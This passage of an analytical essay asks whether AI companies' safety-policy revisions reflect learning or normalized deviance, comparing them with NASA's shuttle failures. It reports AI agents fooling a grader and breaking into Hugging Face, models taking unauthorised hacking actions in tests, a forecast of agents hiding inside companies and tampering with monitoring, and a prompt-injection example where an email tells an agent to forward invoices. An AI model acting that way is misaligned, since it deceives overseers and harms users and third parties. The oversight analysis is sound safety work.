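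Production pressure and weak oversight are clearly present, and there are real but isolated examples of the other two conditions. That is enough to take the warning seriously, but not to estimate how likely a disaster is, and Barkett and colleagues concede that they can't offer a "smoking gun". They also accept that AI companies are much more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing was. They argue that awareness can't prevent drift if the organisation itself stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

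Most importantly, they concede that the same facts could also be evidence of learning. A company that keeps rewriting its safety policy may be lowering its standards, or it may be learning which of its original rules made sense.

### Deviance from what?

NASA's engineers expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings, so any contact was a clear deviation. AI developers have no standard this clear for misalignment. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or just taught it to do well on the tests. Cotra therefore worries that people want to audit AI companies before the science is ready.

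When no standard exists, a company can drift more easily, and it is harder to accuse the company of departing from one. On a road with no speed limit, for example, drivers tend to match the traffic around them, so traffic can get a little faster every year without anyone breaking a rule. Barkett and colleagues think AI companies are in this position, with current practice serving as the standard.

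The closest thing to a fixed standard is the capability thresholds that companies set for themselves, beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards. But it can be hard to tell when a model has crossed one. Until early 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than the company would like.

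Two weeks later Anthropic replaced its whole policy. Under the current version, a model reaches the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling is a demanding test. If progress normally multiplies a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, doubling the rate would mean two years' progress in one, or

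9 × 9 = 81.

The February result probably didn't cause the rewrite, which must have taken longer than two weeks to prepare, though the change looks a lot like raising a threshold just as the models were about to reach it. Anthropic also now covers misalignment under a separate threshold and promises to report on it regularly.

The new threshold is also hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In the same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure. These abilities are harder to measure than the damage to a burnt ring, which Thiokol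 could measure to a thousandth of an inch.

### Do safety policies follow evidence or competition?

Barkett and colleagues suggest distinguishing learning from drift by looking at why and how a company changes its safety policy. A company that is learning would respond to new safety information and refine or strengthen its thresholds. A company that is drifting would respond to competition, making its rules more permissive and further entrenching clauses that let it adjust to its rivals.

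They propose this test but don't carry it out. The main candidates are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in beta the same year.

| Date | Policy | Main changes | Apparent reason | Which explanation fits better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Tests every six months instead of every three | Anthropic had missed a deadline and thought that rushed tests were worse | Either |
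| March 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.1 | A new weapons threshold, and two thresholds for AI research instead of one | A clearer idea of which abilities need stronger safeguards | Learning |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Mass manipulation no longer a critical risk, and a clause about rivals' releases | Partly competition | Drift |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | More kinds of insider exempt from a security standard | Anthropic's summary gives none | Unclear, but looser |
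| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | No unilateral promise to keep risk acceptable, but regular risk reports | Competition, according to Anthropic | Drift on the promise, learning on the reports |
| April–May 2026 | Anthropic, versions 3.1 to 3.3 | Clearer thresholds and more control over who reviews the reports | Readers' comments and a closer look at the threats | Learning |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, rewrite announced | A new version of the whole framework | The Hugging Face break-in and a model's hacking ability | Learning |

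The October 2024 change shows how hard it can be to tell the explanations apart. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several small breaches. It had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It responded to the late tests by doubling the time allowed. Drift often begins when an organization changes a rule after breaking it, but allowing more time is also an improvement if the tests then show what a model can really do.

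OpenAI's 2025 revision has more to do with competition. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the overall risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and still keep its own safeguards more protective. Even with those conditions, the clause is the kind Barkett and colleagues would expect from a drifting company. The same revision stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

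Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite made the biggest change to a promise. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. Its reason is that if a careful company stopped alone, careless ones would take the lead. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet.

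That counts as drift under the proposed test. But normalization in Vaughan's sense happens without people noticing, and Anthropic published the change and its reason. It also added risk reports and outside reviews, which give people more to check. An open retreat like this may be easier to criticise and reverse than a gradual one. It still weakens the correction argument, because fixing a serious fault may require a company to stop while its competitors continue.

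OpenAI's latest revision points the other way. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework after the break-in and after finding that its upcoming model Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Both are new safety information. The other half of the test is whether the rules will become stricter, and the announcement alone can't show that.

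Most of the technical changes therefore look like learning, while competition influenced two of the largest changes to what the companies promise. With so few revisions, this is only a rough pattern. The timing of a revision is also weak evidence. Suppose a company's rivals release ten important models a year on random dates. The chance that at least one of them came out in the 30 days before any given revision is

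1 − (1 − 30 ÷ 365)¹⁰ ≈ 0.58.

A researcher who matched revisions to rivals' releases would thus link more than half of the revisions to a "competitive event" by chance. Companies' stated reasons are more informative, but the companies choose which ones to publish. Internal drafts would be better evidence, especially if they showed which proposed rules the company dropped and who objected.

### Companies that publicise the danger

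After *Columbia*, NASA's shuttle programme manager told reporters that the agency had been comfortable with falling foam. The heads of AI companies, by contrast, often voice concern about the risks of their technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote two essays in 2026 arguing that AI is advancing too fast to be safe and calling for laws to slow it down. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

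The pause is better evidence than the essays, because it costs Anthropic money. Anthropic's policy allows a pause but doesn't require one, so the company did more than it had promised, but it can also end the pause whenever it likes. It plans to publish a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). That policy might make the next pause less dependent on one company's judgement at the time.

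Barkett and colleagues point out that publicity can be good for business. Amodei agrees, and regards this as a strength. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", but admits that it works best if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

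A company that attracts staff through its reputation for safety has a reason to look safe as well as to be safe. Outsiders can at least compare its public warnings with its later decisions. Thiokol's engineers wrote equally alarming memos about the O-rings, but the public didn't see them until after the accident.

### "It worked last time"

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses a narrower comparison made by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. It concerns prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. Suppose you ask an agent to summarise your email, and one message contains an instruction to forward your invoices to a stranger. The agent may obey that instruction, because it can't reliably distinguish your instructions from the stranger's.

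A careful company would make the agent ask a person before sending anything. But approving every email is tiresome, and after a few months without trouble, somebody switches the approvals off because, in Rehberger's words, "it worked last time". He thinks companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

To see how misleading that can be, suppose that one hidden instruction in 1,000 succeeds. If attackers try only 100 times, the chance that none of them succeeds is

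0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

If they try 10,000 times, it falls to about 1 in 22,000. The agent is equally easy to fool in both cases, so a quiet year may only mean that few people have tried.

In one respect, this version fits the O-ring case better than the broader argument does, because it includes a known fault and a clear standard that software shouldn't take important actions just because a stranger tells it to. It is less clear that companies have stopped seeing the fault. Some may know that their agents are easy to fool and sell them anyway, which would be closer to cutting corners than to normalizing deviance. Willison worries that nobody will care until an attack causes serious economic harm.

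### Safe because it can't, or because it won't?

A small child may be safe from the medicine cupboard because it is locked or because the child can't reach it. Both work today, but only the lock will still work in two years, when the child is taller.

METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) raised a similar problem with Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess, like Anthropic's, was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

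They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic itself considers it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in most situations and nobody knew.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have blocked publication or removed any part of the text. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say their conclusions stayed the same.

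Limited ability was already part of the case a year earlier, in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. That argument was sensible for those models, but it gets weaker with each more capable release. An AI developer could therefore end up with less protection even if it kept its standards the same. This is an important difference from NASA, whose boosters didn't become more powerful each time they flew safely.

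### Was Hugging Face an early warning or the last one?

The correction argument depends on dangerous behaviour becoming visible while people can still correct it. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) think that the recent incidents support this view, because OpenAI's agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely to fairly small damage. They believe that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and they are cautiously optimistic that better methods can keep up with more capable models.

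They also conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, and that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking. They admitted, too, that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This matters most here, because their optimism depends on companies using the methods that would work. They now want standards for how AI companies are run, which is close to what Barkett and colleagues recommend.

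Cotra, who helped investigate the break-in, fears it may be the last warning this clear. She thinks the agents could easily have put the effort they spent fooling the grader into fooling people. In late August, she predicted that within about six months, agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. Such agents could then tamper with the company's monitoring and influence the training of later models.

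The two sides mostly agree about what happened but disagree about what the agents' carelessness means. The agents may have lacked the skill to cover their tracks, or they may not have expected anyone to check. Cotra is right that the break-in doesn't show how good the agents would have been at deceiving people, since they showed little sign of trying. But it doesn't follow that the next group of agents will try, or that they will succeed the first time. Her forecast is also about what agents will be able to do, and predicting that they will do it takes a further argument.

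Other incidents suggest that some early warnings are visible only to someone who looks for them. In August 2026, Anthropic found a fourth case in which one of its models had broken into a real system during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates the case to January, so the evidence had been in the company's records for about seven months. Anthropic's first search missed it, and the company came across it only while preparing material for METR. The warning still came while the harm was limited, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect.

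### Searching the records and running the test again

After finding that case, Anthropic searched about 481 million records. Software first picked out the 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, that showed signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as serious. Shuttle engineers could not have searched every second of every flight this way. But one version of Claude was checking the work of others, so it might have missed a fault it shared with them.

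Developers can also repeat an incident. NASA couldn't launch *Challenger* again to see how often the joint would fail at 31°F. The UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking test on Anthropic's Mythos 5 43 times, and the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of them, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is a rate of about 21 percent. A single run would probably have looked fine, but ten runs would have had about a 90 percent chance of revealing the problem:

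1 − (34 ÷ 43)¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

The same method can check a repair. Suppose Anthropic retrained the model and got 43 clean runs. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, that would rule out a failure rate above about 6.7 percent. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 clean runs. A space agency could never afford that many launches, but an AI company can run a test 3,000 times. It would be better to run those tests without an internet connection.

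However, each new model needs its own test runs. It may also need a new test, because it might recognise the old one or have learned to do something harmful that the old test doesn't cover.
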